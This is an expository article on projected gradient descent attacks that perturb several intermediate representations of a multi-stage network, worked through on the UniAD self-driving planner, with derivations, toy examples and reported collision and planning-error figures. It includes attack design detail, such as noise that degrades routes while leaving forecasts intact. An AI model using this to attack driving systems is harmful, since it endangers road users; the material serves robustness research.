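# Projected gradient descent attacks on multi-stage pipelines: perturbing several intermediate representations at once

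## Background: adversarial perturbations, projected gradient descent and chains of modules

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a neural network's input, computed to make the network's output wrong. In the usual example, an attacker changes every pixel of a photograph too slightly for anyone to notice, and a classifier that labelled the original correctly mislabels the altered version. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to compute such changes when the attacker can inspect the network. Most work on PGD concerns one network with one input, but some AI systems are pipelines of several networks, each of which works on the previous one's output. An attacker with enough access can perturb the inputs to all the stages together. Wang, Zhang and colleagues built such an attack in *Attack End-to-End Autonomous Driving through Module-Wise Noise* (2024), against UniAD,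 a driving model that plans a route from camera images.

### Adversarial examples and the attacker's knowledge

Write $x$ for the input, $y$ for the correct output and $f_\theta$ for a network with learned parameters $\theta$. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, give the usual definition. An adversarial example is an input $x^{adv}$ for which

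$$f_\theta(x^{adv}) \neq y \quad \text{although} \quad \|x^{adv}-x\|_p < \epsilon.$$

The difference $\delta = x^{adv}-x$ is the perturbation, the double bars stand for a norm (a measure of size), and $\epsilon$ is the budget. For a classifier, the first condition clearly shows whether an attack succeeded. A driving model outputs a route, and almost any change to the images shifts the route by a few millimetres, so an attack on it has to be judged by how wrong the output gets. Attackers therefore maximise a loss, the same measure of error that training minimises.

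Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. In the taxonomy of NIST (2025), the US standards institute, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data, architecture and hyperparameters. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing and may only be able to send queries. Grey-box attackers fall in between, for instance knowing the architecture but not the parameters. White-box access is a very strong assumption, but NIST makes it because it tests a system against the worst case.

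PGD needs white-box access because it uses the model's gradients. Anyone can download UniAD's public code and weights and compute gradients at any point inside the model, but this doesn't let them change the model's internal values while it runs in a moving car. Zhang and colleagues assume their white-box attacker can do both, and restrict their black-box attacker to adding noise to the images.

### Two ways to measure a perturbation

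The perturbation $\delta = (2, -1, 2)$ has an l-infinity norm of 2, which is its largest absolute entry, and an l2 norm of $\sqrt{4+1+4} = 3$, which is its ordinary length. A budget of 2.5 therefore allows this perturbation under the l-infinity norm but not under the l2 norm. In three dimensions, the points within an l-infinity budget form a cube around the original point, and those within an l2 budget form a ball.

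If each of $d$ numbers changes by $\epsilon$, the l-infinity norm of the change is $\epsilon$ and the l2 norm is $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$, so the gap between the norms widens as $d$ grows. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 numbers, so changing each by 8 brightness levels gives an l-infinity norm of 8 and an l2 norm of about 443. A budget is therefore hard to interpret unless its norm is stated. The same l2 budget, spread evenly, also allows a much smaller change to each number in a long list than in a short one.

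### Projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into a single formula:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

$S$ is the set of allowed perturbations and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over the data. The inner maximisation is the attack. The outer minimisation is the training of a model that withstands it. The inner problem has no neat solution, because the loss of a deep network has many local maxima, so PGD climbs in small steps:

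$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

The formula reads best from the inside out. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ is a list with one entry for each number in the input, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises when that number goes up. The function $\mathrm{sgn}$ keeps only whether an entry is positive or negative. The step size $\alpha$ fixes how far each number then moves. Finally $\Pi$, the projection, takes a point that has left the allowed set back to the nearest allowed point. (The word "descent" is there because the method descends on the negative of the loss.)

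Suppose the l-infinity budget is 8, the step size is 2, the noise so far is $(7, -3, -8)$ and the gradient is $(0.003, -1.2, 0.4)$. The gradient's signs are plus, minus, plus, so the step changes the noise to $(9, -5, -6)$. The first entry is over budget, and projection cuts it to 8. Before projection, the step moved the first two entries by the same amount, 2, although the second gradient entry is 400 times as large in magnitude as the first.

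For images, l-infinity projection amounts to clipping each pixel so that it stays within $\epsilon$ of its original value and within the valid range from 0 to 255, as *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) points out. In the l2 case, *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) gives the rule that the attacker divides the gradient by its l2 norm instead of taking signs. Projection then shrinks every component of the perturbation by the same factor. With an l2 budget of 1.5, the example perturbation $(2, -1, 2)$ becomes $(1, -0.5, 1)$.

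Mądry and colleagues discarded the gradient's size and kept only its sign because this makes the step size easier to choose, since raw gradients can differ by orders of magnitude from one network to the next, while a sign step always has a known length. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, they took 40 steps of 0.01 under a budget of 0.3. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, they trained with 7 steps of 2 under a budget of 8. The steps together need to be able to travel further than the budget, as they can in both cases. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) reports that on tabular cybersecurity data, ten-step PGD with small steps was weaker than the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the older attack that uses the whole budget in one step. PGD overtook FGSM only at step sizes of 0.05 and above, mostly because ten steps of 0.01 cover only a third of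 a budget of 0.30.

PGD usually starts at a random point within the budget instead of at the clean input, which the formula doesn't show, and a careful attacker repeats the run from several such points. In experiments on two small image datasets, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of five example images per dataset. The end points lay far apart but had almost the same loss. From these results they conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not find much better perturbations than PGD does, and they called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary.

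Nine years on, PGD is still a default test of robustness, though researchers trust a single run of it less. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, treats it as a strong white-box benchmark and warns that results depend heavily on the settings. A defence can also stall PGD by making the gradients uninformative without removing the weakness, a problem called gradient masking. Durgule tested a small network that classifies pictures of clothing. Each attack ran for 20 steps, with a step size of a quarter of the perturbation budget, and the worst of three random starts counted.

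The common remedy is to run several attacks. AutoAttack is a fixed set of four: two versions of Auto-PGD, which adapts its step size during the attack, and two attacks of other kinds (*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, 2026). According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), AutoAttack is now the standard tool of RobustBench, the reference benchmark for robustness.

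The most detailed comparison, *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks and scored each by how close it came, over a range of budgets, to the best result that any of them found. For l-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 97.5%, ordinary PGD between 91% and 95%, and FGSM about 63%. The choice of software mattered more than the choice between PGD and Auto-PGD. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, two implementations of Auto-PGD scored 97% and 39%, apparently because their default losses differed. Although a successful PGD attack shows that the model can be fooled on that input, a failed one may only mean that the settings were poorly chosen.

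All of these tests used classifiers. A planned route has no class scores, so AutoAttack's built-in losses do not apply directly, and anyone attacking a driving model has to choose a loss.

### Gradients inside a chain

A pipeline of $n$ stages is a chain of functions:

$$z_0 = x, \qquad z_i = f_i(z_{i-1}), \quad i = 1, \dots, n.$$

Each stage $f_i$ is a differentiable module. The last result $z_n$ is the system's output, and $z_1, \dots, z_{n-1}$ are intermediate representations, the numbers that one stage passes to a later one. An interface is the point where this handover happens. Wang and colleagues describe their driving model this way in different notation.

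Calculating how a change at one interface affects the end of the chain requires the Jacobian of each stage. The entry in row $a$ and column $b$ of the Jacobian $J_i$ is the rate at which the $a$-th output of stage $i$ changes as its $b$-th input rises. A stage that takes three numbers and returns two has a Jacobian with two rows and three columns.

Now let $g_i$ be the gradient of a loss $L$ with respect to $z_i$, where $L$ depends on the final output. The chain rule of calculus links neighbouring gradients:

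$$g_{i-1} = J_i^{\top} g_i, \qquad \text{and so} \qquad g_k = J_{k+1}^{\top} J_{k+2}^{\top} \cdots J_n^{\top}\, g_n.$$

The raised $\top$ means that rows and columns swap places. The calculation starts at the output and works backwards, one multiplication per stage.

We can check this on a chain of two stages that each act on a single number. Let the first stage triple its input and the second square it, and let the loss be the final output. An input of 1 gives $z_1 = 3$ and $z_2 = 9$. The gradient at the output is 1. The derivative of the square at $z_1 = 3$ is $2 \times 3 = 6$, so the gradient at the interface is 6. The first stage multiplies this by 3, so the gradient at the input is 18. Raising the input from 1 to 1.01 raises the output by about 0.18, which is 18 times the change in the input.

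Deep learning software does this backward calculation, known as backpropagation, in every training step. An input-only attack perturbs only what enters the first stage, so it uses $g_0$ and discards $g_{n-1}, \dots, g_1$, which had to be computed first. A joint attack keeps them and uses each to update the noise at the corresponding interface. Using these additional gradients therefore requires little beyond the memory to store them.

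This works only if every operation along the way has a usable derivative. A hard decision in the middle, such as deleting all detections below a threshold, can block the gradient.

### UniAD, the running case

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023) introduced UniAD (Unified Autonomous Driving) in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*. Older industrial systems ran separate models for detection, prediction and planning. UniAD combines these tasks in one network whose parts pass each other lists of learned numbers, called queries, instead of finished boxes and labels, so gradients can flow between them. It won the best paper award at CVPR 2023, a leading computer vision conference, and a survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), calls it a conceptual turning point. Later models include VAD, which describes the scene with vectors, and PARA-Drive, which aims to run in parallel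 and in real time.

The model takes images from cameras around the car, and an encoder turns them into a bird's-eye-view feature, a grid seen from above that covers about 102 by 102 metres. Two perception stages work on this grid. TrackFormer detects other road users and follows them from frame to frame, and MapFormer marks out lanes, dividers, crossings and drivable area. MotionFormer combines their results and forecasts six possible trajectories for each road user over the next six seconds, while OccFormer predicts which cells of the grid will be occupied over the next two seconds. Finally, the planner takes a command such as "turn left" and a query representing the car itself, and outputs a route for the next three seconds.

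The handovers are large, as the sizes given by Hu and colleagues show:

| Intermediate representation | Comes from | Goes to | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird's-eye-view feature | camera encoder | all five stages | 200 × 200 × 256 |
| Agent features | TrackFormer | MotionFormer, OccFormer | 256 per road user |
| Map features | MapFormer | MotionFormer | 300 × 256 |
| Motion features | MotionFormer | OccFormer | 256 per road user |
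| Occupancy map | OccFormer | final adjustment of the route | 200 × 200 per time step |

UniAD is not a strict chain, because the bird's-eye-view feature, about ten million numbers, goes directly to every stage, including the planner. The chain rule still holds where paths branch and rejoin, and the gradients along the different paths add up. The direct path also means that corrupting the tracker's output alone does not remove everything the planner can use. Hu and colleagues show a scene in which the tracker misses a stationary car in two consecutive frames, but the planner's attention weights are still high at that spot.

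Gradients cannot pass through one of the handovers between modules. After the planner has produced a route, a separate optimisation moves it away from cells that OccFormer predicts to be occupied. Wang and colleagues treat this step as non-differentiable and add no noise to the occupancy map.

Each of the five stages has a stage loss, which measures the stage's error on its own task, and the final phase of training minimises the sum of the five losses. An attacker can reuse these losses unchanged.

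### The dataset and its measures

Hu and colleagues tested UniAD on nuScenes, a large public collection of recorded and annotated drives, and Wang and colleagues ran their attack on its validation split. Three measures matter most for what follows. Planning error is the average distance in metres between the planned trajectory and the one the recorded car drove. Without an attack, UniAD's planning error was 0.48 metres after one second, 0.96 after two and 1.65 after three, an average of 1.03. The collision rate is the share of planned trajectories that would run into an obstacle in the recording, and UniAD's averaged 0.31%. AMOTA, the tracking score, averages accuracy over different levels of recall (the share of real objects found) and deducts for false detections, missed objects and confused identities. It runs from 0 to 1, and UniAD scored 0.359.

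The two planning measures come from open-loop evaluation, in which the model plans a route against a fixed recording and the car never drives it. *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) noted that UniAD had no closed-loop test at that time, meaning one in which the car follows its plan and the surroundings respond. Later in 2024, Zhang and colleagues used a closed-loop simulator, CARLA, in their work on robust training. In an open-loop test, a planning error of five metres means that the planned route is five metres from the one a human driver took. The test cannot show whether the car would have corrected itself half a second later or hit something that the recording does not contain.

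## One noise term per stage: the formulation and the algorithm

In a joint attack, each stage still receives the previous stage's output, but the attacker first adds a separate noise term to it:

$$z_i = f_i(z_{i-1} + \delta_{i-1}), \qquad i = 1, \dots, n.$$

The term $\delta_0$ is ordinary noise on the input. The others, $\delta_1$ to $\delta_{n-1}$, are added at the interfaces between stages, and setting them all to zero recovers the input-only attack. Wang and colleagues search for noise terms that stay within a size limit and make the final output wrong by maximising the sum of the five stage losses minus a penalty on the size of the noise.

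In this formula, $z_{i-1}$ already contains the effects of all earlier noise. Suppose noise on the camera images shifts one number in an intermediate representation from 0.50 to 0.90, and the attacker adds another 0.20 at the interface, so the next stage receives 1.10. The budget at that interface limits only the 0.20, while the shift of 0.40 is limited only by the budget on the images.

### The five noise terms in UniAD

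UniAD branches, so its noise terms belong to connections between particular stages. *RobustE2E* (2024), a benchmark that includes a more general version of the module-wise attack, places them as follows:

| Noise term | What it perturbs | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|
| $N_I$ | camera images | camera encoder, and through it every stage |
| $N_A$ | agent features from TrackFormer | MotionFormer |
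| $N_M$ | map features from MapFormer | MotionFormer |
| $N_T$ | predicted states of road users, from MotionFormer | OccFormer |
| $N_E$ | the car's own intention, from MotionFormer | planner |

The last term, $N_E$, acts on the ego-vehicle query, which represents the car. According to Hu and colleagues, this query starts in TrackFormer alongside the queries for other road users and interacts with them in MotionFormer before it reaches the planner. $N_E$ is therefore the noise term closest to the planned route.

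"One noise term per stage" is a slightly loose description of this arrangement. MotionFormer receives two terms of its own, while TrackFormer and MapFormer share a single term, the image noise. Zhang and colleagues, who inject noise to train the model, also use five terms, but assign one each to tracking, mapping, motion, occupancy and planning.

Neither list has a term for the bird's-eye-view feature. In Wang and colleagues' attack, only the image noise can corrupt this feature, so noise at the later interfaces doesn't affect the scene information the planner gets directly from it.

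The size of the agent features varies with the number of road users, which complicates the attack. According to *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving Supplementary Material* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023), UniAD accepts a new detection at inference only if its confidence score is at least 0.4, and drops a road user it already follows only after the score has stayed below 0.35 for two seconds. Image noise can push a new detection across the threshold between two iterations of the attack, and noise stored for twelve road users does not fit a scene with eleven. Neither attack paper's algorithm includes a step for this, so an implementation has to hold the set of road users fixed or match the old noise to those that remain.

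### Which interfaces to perturb

Wang and colleagues picked their five places by going through UniAD's architecture. *RobustE2E* turns the choice into a rule that also works for other models. The attacker first lists the candidate features, $C$, meaning everything that an upstream stage hands to a downstream one. The attacker then traces each candidate through the model's computation graph, $G$. This graph is the record that deep learning software keeps of which operation produced each number from which others, and backpropagation follows it in reverse. The attack perturbs the candidates that stay in the graph through later stages:

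$$S = \{\, z_j : z_j \in C \text{ and } z_j \in G \,\}.$$

The rule is meant to let the later tasks' losses guide each noise term. A feature that drops out of the graph gets no gradient from those losses, so PGD cannot choose a direction in which to perturb it.

The set $S$ records where a gradient attack can operate, which may differ from where the system is weak. A feature can stay in the graph and have a gradient everywhere but hardly move the route, and the rule would still keep it. The rule would also exclude a feature that strongly affects the output but passes through a hard decision on its way to the planner. Someone with write access to that feature could still damage the output by trial and error or by overwriting it.

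### One iteration, step by step

The attacker holds the model's parameters fixed throughout and changes only the noise. For each batch of data, the attack runs like this:

1. During the first forward pass, the attacker draws each noise term uniformly at random from within its budget. The draws have to follow the order of the stages, because each term must match the shape of the output that it perturbs.
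2. The encoder processes the images plus $N_I$. TrackFormer and MapFormer run on the result, and the attacker adds $N_A$ and $N_M$ to their outputs. MotionFormer runs on these, and the attacker adds $N_T$ and $N_E$ to what it passes on. The software keeps all five terms in memory until the planner has finished.
3. The attacker adds up the stage losses, subtracts the noise penalty and runs one backward pass, which yields the gradient for every noise term.
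4. All five terms take a sign step together, and projection returns any that exceed their budget.
5. The updated noise becomes the starting point for the next iteration, which repeats steps 2 to 4.

Written as a formula, the update for noise term $i$ is

$$N_i^{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\Big(N_i^t + \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{k}}\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_{N_i} L_{adv}\big)\Big),$$

where $L_{adv}$ is the summed loss minus the penalty and $k$ is the number of iterations. Wang and colleagues set $k = 10$, while the experiments in *RobustE2E* used five iterations. After the last update, the attacker runs the model once more with the final noise in place.

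With $k = 10$, one step is about 0.32 times the budget. For camera images with a budget of 8 brightness levels, each colour value moves by about 2.5 levels per step. Wang and colleagues give no reason for the square root, but it lets ten steps cover a total of about 3.2 times the budget, so a noise value that starts at $-\epsilon$ can reach $+\epsilon$ in seven steps. If each step were $\epsilon/k$, the same value would only reach zero after ten steps. Raising $k$ makes each step smaller but increases the total distance the steps can cover, which is $\sqrt{k}\,\epsilon$.

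Sign steps matter more here than in an attack on the input alone. The gradient for an image pixel passes back through many more layers than the gradient for an agent feature, and the two can differ greatly in size. With raw gradients, each noise term would need its own step size.

### Moving all the noise terms at once

The backward pass calculates each gradient at the current values of all the noise terms, and the attacker then updates all the terms. Because $\delta_0$ changes along with $\delta_1$, the second stage no longer receives the input at which the attacker calculated the gradient for $\delta_1$.

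Maroñas Molano, Albiol Colomer and Paredes Palacios (2017) described this problem in *Adversarial Training with Ladder Networks* when they considered adding adversarial noise at every layer of a network during training. Their exact solution perturbs one layer at a time and repeats the forward and backward calculation from that layer onwards. By their count, noise at layer $l$ of an $L$-layer network takes $2(L-l)$ operations between layers. The total for five layers is 30 operations, compared with 10 for a single pass shared by all layers, and the gap grows with depth.

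They proposed the less computationally demanding approximation instead, in which the noise for all layers comes from the first pass. They hypothesized that this makes little difference in networks with saturating units such as the sigmoid, whose output barely changes once its input is large. This is only partly reassuring, because a saturated unit's gradient is also close to zero, so the argument covers the cases where noise has the least effect.

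A chain of two squaring stages shows what happens when both terms move:

$$z = (x + \delta_0)^2, \qquad L = (z + \delta_1)^2, \qquad x = 1.$$

With no noise, $z$ and $L$ are both 1. The gradient for $\delta_1$ is $2(z+\delta_1) = 2$. The gradient for $\delta_0$ is this value times the slope of the first stage, $2(x+\delta_0) = 2$, so it equals 4. Both gradients are positive, so a sign step of 0.1 raises both noise terms to 0.1.

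| Noise terms that move | Input to the second stage | Loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.00 | 1.000 | – |
| $\delta_0$ only | 1.21 | 1.464 | 0.464 |
| $\delta_1$ only | 1.10 | 1.210 | 0.210 |
| both | 1.31 | 1.716 | 0.716 |

The joint gain of 0.716 exceeds the sum of the separate gains, 0.674, by 0.042 because of the curvature of the second square. Noise at the interface adds $2z\delta_1 + \delta_1^2$ to the loss, which is 0.210 when $z$ is 1 and 0.252 once $\delta_0$ has raised $z$ to 1.21. The attacker computed a gradient of 2 for $\delta_1$ before $\delta_0$ moved, and the true slope after the move is 2.42. This difference doesn't affect the step, which uses only the gradient's sign, because both values are positive.

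The joint attacker in this example was also allowed more noise. Input noise of 0.2 with no noise at the interface would have raised the loss to 2.074, well above the joint result.

The interaction can also work against the attacker. With the same first stage, the loss $L = 1 - (z + \delta_1 - 1.2)^2$ starts at 0.96 and peaks when the second stage's input is 1.2. Both gradients are again positive. Moving $\delta_0$ alone brings the input to 1.21 and the loss to 0.9999, and moving $\delta_1$ alone brings the loss to 0.99. Moving both overshoots the peak and gives a loss of 0.988, lower than moving either alone. The gradient for $\delta_1$ becomes negative once $\delta_0$ has moved, which the attacker would have found by recalculating it at that point.

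Ordinary PGD has the same weakness. It moves thousands of pixels at once, each according to a gradient calculated before the others moved. The joint gradient over all the noise terms is exact at the point where the backward pass computes it, and the error comes from taking a step of finite length. Wang and colleagues recalculate all the gradients ten times with the current noise in place, so errors do not persist from one iteration to the next. Steps of a third of the budget are still large, so the last update may overshoot. A cautious attacker would record the loss at every iteration and keep the best noise found.

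### The backward pass as an adjoint recursion

Optimal control is the mathematics of steering a system through a sequence of states when each action affects all later states. A network fits this description if we treat layers as moments in time and the numbers passed between them as states. In *You Only Propagate Once*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) used this correspondence to speed up robust training. They describe the training as a game in which one player controls the weights to lower the loss and the other controls the noise to raise it.

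The central quantity in such problems is the co-state, also called the adjoint. It measures how much the final result would change if the state at a given moment changed slightly. In *You Only Propagate Once* it follows from a function called the Hamiltonian. Leaving out the terms for regularisation, this is

$$H_t(x_t, p_{t+1}, \theta_t) = p_{t+1} \cdot f_t(x_t, \theta_t), \qquad p_t = \nabla_x H_t = J_t^{\top} p_{t+1},$$

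where $J_t$ is the Jacobian of layer $t$. The recursion starts from the gradient of the loss at the output, with a minus sign because the convention there is to maximise. It is the backward calculation from the background section under another name, as the paper shows in a lemma.

A joint attack that maximises a sum of stage losses needs one addition, because some losses arise before the end of the chain. Let $\ell_i$ be the loss of stage $i$ and $p_i$ the gradient of the whole sum with respect to that stage's output. The recursion runs from $i = n$ down to 1:

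$$p_n = \nabla \ell_n(z_n), \qquad q_{i-1} = J_i^{\top} p_i, \qquad p_{i-1} = q_{i-1} + \nabla \ell_{i-1}(z_{i-1}).$$

The Jacobian $J_i$ is evaluated at the perturbed input $z_{i-1} + \delta_{i-1}$, and the last equation stops at $i = 2$ because the images have no loss. The vector $q_{i-1}$ is the gradient of the summed loss with respect to the noise term $\delta_{i-1}$. The recursion adds the gradient of each stage's loss only after computing the gradient for the noise at that stage's output, so no noise term receives a gradient from the loss of a stage upstream of it. In UniAD, for example, the tracking loss affects the gradient for the image noise but not the gradient for the noise on the agent features. The noise penalty adds a separate term to each $q_{i-1}$ that depends only on $\delta_{i-1}$.

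In the scalar example, the recursion starts with $p_2 = 1$. The second stage multiplies this by 2, so $q_1 = 2$, and the first stage doubles it again to $q_0 = 4$. These are the two gradients calculated above.

The adversary in *You Only Propagate Once* acts only on the input, so its noise appears only in the first layer's Hamiltonian, a fact that *Robust Deep Learning as Optimal Control* (2020) also builds on. *You Only Propagate Once* can therefore calculate the co-state just after the first layer with one full pass, freeze it, and update the noise several times using only the first layer. With five full passes and two updates after each, it makes ten updates with about half the computation of ten-step PGD. The frozen co-state becomes slightly wrong as soon as the noise changes, which is the same kind of error as in simultaneous updates. In the 2019 experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, models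 trained this way were about as robust as models trained with PGD and took a fifth to a quarter of the time to train. Somewhat outdated gradients were evidently good enough for noise on the input of an image classifier, although the total number of updates had to be slightly larger than for PGD.

In a joint attack the adversary has an action at every stage, and each Hamiltonian contains a noise term:

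$$H_i = p_i \cdot f_i(z_{i-1} + \delta_{i-1}).$$

Given $p_i$, the attacker can update $\delta_{i-1}$ using stage $i$ alone. The shortcut would therefore apply here too, with several low-compute updates inside each stage between full passes. It would also be riskier, because changing the noise at every interface would make all the frozen co-states outdated at once. Wang and colleagues avoid this by running the full model for every update.

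### Stages that block the gradient

The recursion breaks down at UniAD's final correction of the route, which is why the attack has no noise term for the occupancy map.

Hu and colleagues describe this correction as using Newton's method to find the route that minimizes an objective. One term keeps the route near the planner's proposal, and the other pushes it away from nearby occupied cells by adding a bell-shaped penalty around each. The objective changes smoothly with the route but not with OccFormer's predictions, because the search uses a binary map in which each cell either counts as occupied or is ignored. Hu and colleagues explain in the supplement that an earlier step merges the predictions for individual road users by taking the largest value at each cell. A small change in a predicted probability usually leaves the binary map unchanged, in which case the derivative is zero.

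The model also runs this search only at inference, so the attacker's planning loss, taken from training, measures the route before the search corrects it. $N_T$ can still corrupt the occupancy map through OccFormer, and the corrupted map can change the final route, but the attack does not use this effect when choosing its noise.

Other attacks replace the blocking step with a differentiable stand-in. Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026), in *Off the Rails*, attacked driving planners that score a fixed set of candidate routes and output the one with the highest score. Picking the top score is a hard decision. To obtain gradients, they replaced it with a weighted average of all the candidates:

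$$\hat\tau_\beta = \sum_v \mathrm{softmax}(\beta \ell_v)\, \tau^{(v)},$$

where $\ell_v$ is the score of candidate route $\tau^{(v)}$. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the weights favour the best candidate.

Suppose two candidate routes score 2.0 and 1.9, and the first goes straight while the second ends 3 metres to the left. The real planner goes straight. With $\beta = 10$, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27, and the average route ends 0.81 metres to the left. Changing either score shifts this average, which gives the attacker a gradient to follow. With $\beta = 100$, the average is almost identical to the real choice, but the gradient has nearly vanished. With a low $\beta$, the average may be a route that the planner could never choose, such as one straight into an obstacle when the candidates swerve left and right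 around it.

Bouzidi and colleagues used the average only to compute the noise and tested the result on the unmodified planners. Their attack changed only the front camera's image, with a budget of 8 out of 255 brightness levels and 20 PGD steps. Under attack, the four planners had collision rates between 25.8% and 50.7%, so gradients computed through the average also worked against the hard choice. The same averaging could soften the step in UniAD that takes the largest value at each cell, but the search that follows would still need separate treatment.

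A stand-in can also be a trained network. Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021), in *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, attacked cameras whose built-in image processor turns raw sensor readings into a colour image for a classifier. The processor is a proprietary chip with no accessible gradients, so they trained a neural network to approximate its output and ran PGD through that network. The first version's images looked much like the chip's, but the attacks often failed on the real camera. PGD depends on gradients, which can differ even when the outputs are similar. They then fine-tuned the network on perturbed copies of the images under attack, paired with the chip's true output for each copy. With these local stand-ins, the attack on a chosen processor fooled the system 92% of the time.

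When the obstacle is an optimisation inside the model, as in UniAD's route correction, the attacker can sometimes differentiate through it. Suppose that the first stage of the scalar example did not compute $x^2$ directly but searched for the number $\theta$ that minimises $c = \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - x^2)^2$. At the minimum, the derivative of $c$ with respect to $\theta$ is zero, and it has to stay zero when $x$ changes slightly. This condition fixes how fast the solution moves:

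$$\frac{d\theta^*}{dx} = -\left(\frac{\partial^2 c}{\partial \theta^2}\right)^{-1} \frac{\partial^2 c}{\partial \theta\, \partial x} = -(1)^{-1}(-2x) = 2x.$$

At $x = 1$ this is 2, the correct slope. This method, called implicit differentiation, does not require the attacker to follow the search itself. The alternative, unrolling, treats each step of the search as another layer and backpropagates through all of them. If the search starts at $\theta = 0$ and each step halves the remaining distance, the slope is 1 after one step, 1.5 after two and 1.75 after three. Unrolling gives the slope of what the model actually computed, whereas implicit differentiation gives the slope at an exact minimum, which a search with a limited number of steps may never reach.

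In *Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers*, Shor, Fetaya and colleagues (2025) compared these options on a classifier that fits a small neural network to each image and then classifies the image from the fitted parameters, so every prediction includes an optimisation. Full unrolling needs memory in proportion to the number of fitting steps. They also tested two versions that use less memory. In one, the attacker unrolls only a few steps, starting from the solution for the clean image. In the other, the attacker runs all the steps but cuts the backward pass into short segments.

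On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the classifier was 89% accurate without an attack. With a budget of 16 out of 256 brightness levels, implicit differentiation reduced accuracy to 75%, full unrolling to 54%, and both shortened versions to 44%. Full unrolling gives the most complete gradient, but Shor and colleagues suggest it was less effective than the shortened versions because gradients fade as they pass backwards through many fitting steps. At a budget of 32, the best of these attacks reduced accuracy only to 34%, while AutoAttack, which does not depend on gradients alone, reduced it to 5%, showing that much of the apparent robustness was gradient masking.

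To reach the route correction, a joint attacker on UniAD would have to overcome both kinds of obstacle. Implicit differentiation could handle the search for the optimal route if the search converges, but the attacker would first have to replace the occupancy map with a smooth version.

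## What the attack maximises: summed, separate and final-stage losses

The update rule fixes how far each noise term moves in one iteration. The direction comes from a gradient, so the attacker has to choose which loss to differentiate. Wang and colleagues use the same quantity for all five noise terms, the summed loss:

$$L_{att} = L_{track} + L_{map} + L_{motion} + L_{occ} + L_{plan}.$$

The formula has no weights of its own, although UniAD's training losses may already contain some.

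With separate losses, each noise term instead maximises only the loss of the task nearest to it. *RobustE2E* pairs the image noise with the tracking loss, the noise on agent and map features with the motion loss, $N_T$ with the occupancy loss and $N_E$ with the planning loss. A third option is the final-stage loss, where every noise term maximises the planning loss, wherever in the model it enters. If $c(i)$ is the task nearest to noise term $N_i$, the three gradients are

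$$\nabla_{N_i} L_{att} \;\text{(summed)}, \qquad \nabla_{N_i} L_{c(i)} \;\text{(separate)}, \qquad \nabla_{N_i} L_{plan} \;\text{(final-stage)}.$$

The summed and final-stage versions each maximise one function of all the noise terms. The version with separate losses has no such function, so a step that raises one loss can lower another. For example, a step in the image noise that raises the tracking loss may lower the motion loss, undoing part of the increase produced by the noise on the agent features.

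### Which losses reach which noise term

Within one pass, no noise term gets a gradient from the loss of an earlier stage, as follows from the adjoint recursion above. (Noise could reach an earlier stage in the next video frame, if the model stores a perturbed feature and uses it again.) The places where the five terms enter UniAD therefore determine which losses can guide them:

| Noise term | Summed loss | Separate losses | Final-stage loss |
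|---|---|---|---|
| $N_I$, camera images | all five losses | tracking | planning |
| $N_A$, agent features | motion, occupancy, planning | motion | planning |
| $N_M$, map features | motion, occupancy, planning | motion | planning |
| $N_T$, predicted states of road users | occupancy | occupancy | none |
| $N_E$, the car's own intention | planning | planning | planning |

The choice of objective makes no direct difference to $N_E$, because only the planning loss depends on it. $N_T$ can change the route only through the final correction, which the planning loss leaves out, so under the final-stage loss the gradient for $N_T$ is zero and it stays at its random starting value. The three objectives differ mainly in how they affect the images, the agent features and the map features.

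The measurements in *RobustE2E* are consistent with this explanation. When noise entered at one place at a time, only the image noise affected tracking and mapping. It lowered the tracking score by 0.569 on average, almost all of the clean score of 0.576. Noise at $N_T$ made the occupancy forecasts worse but had little effect on planning error. Its effect on the collision rate was slightly clearer, which makes sense if the noise reaches the route only through the collision-avoiding correction.

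### Damage to a task and damage to the route

The same single-stage experiments, from 2024, compared two objectives for each noise term: the loss of the nearest task (task-oriented) and the planning loss (plan-oriented). For motion forecasts, *RobustE2E* measures the error of the forecast trajectory closest to the one the road user actually followed. Task-oriented noise raised this error by 2.32 metres on average, and plan-oriented noise raised it by 0.19 metres. Task-oriented noise also did more damage to tracking, mapping and occupancy. Plan-oriented noise raised planning error more, most clearly when added to the images and the agent features.

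Task-oriented noise on the agent and map features maximises the motion loss directly, so its strong effect on motion error is unsurprising. The small figure of 0.19 metres is more informative, because plan-oriented noise did more harm to the route yet left the forecasts for other road users almost intact. A safety monitor that checked only those forecasts might therefore miss the attack.

*RobustE2E* concludes that making a particular task worse does not necessarily make planning worse, and therefore chooses the summed loss, which spreads the damage fairly evenly over the tasks. That is a good reason if the attacker wants every stage to fail, but if the attacker cares only about the route, the same evidence is a reason to maximise the planning loss instead.

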